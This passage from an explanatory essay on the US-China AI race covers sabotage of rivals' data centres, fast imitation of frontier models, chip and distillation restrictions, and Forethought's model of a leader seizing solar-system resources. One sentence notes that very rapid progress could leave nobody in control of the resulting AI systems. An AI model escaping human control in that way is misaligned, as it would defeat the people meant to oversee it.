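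A follower that expected to fall far behind could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Most models of AI races leave out this form of effort, which reverses the discouragement effect because an attack may look more attractive as the ordinary race becomes more hopeless. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the rapid progress needed for a large lead would raise the risk that nobody controls the resulting systems, in which case the leader would not dominate anyone either.

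Recent events provide some evidence of fast imitation. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and then let anyone download it. Moonshot claimed that it performed about as well as the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire says it is probably the most capable Chinese model, but contrasts the company's claim with a joint assessment by the US and UK governments. A strong model shows that a follower can stay close, but Chinese companies also do original research, so it doesn't show how much of the work was copied.

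New restrictions may soon provide a better test. Parekh reports that in November 2026 the US government and AI companies acted against smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time, and puts the American lead at nine months, up from a previous three to six. It is too early to attribute that change to the restrictions, and estimates of the lead are rough. But if copying and access to American chips have kept Chinese developers close, the gap should widen as the restrictions limit both. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* likewise treats tighter chip controls and measures against distillation as necessary for a large American lead. Anthropic would benefit from both policies, because they would weaken its competitors.

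### From an AI lead to resources in space

Forethought also considers whether a leading country could outgrow other countries by seizing unowned resources. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest of the solar system would dominate economically. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of these resources.

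In the ratio form, where m measures how decisive the contest is, a leader with 60 units of resources against 40 would get 60 percent at m = 1 and 69 percent at m = 2 if both sides committed everything they had. It would get 90 percent only if m were about 5.4. In a less decisive contest, as Forethought notes, the resources of space could make an existing dominance permanent but not create one.
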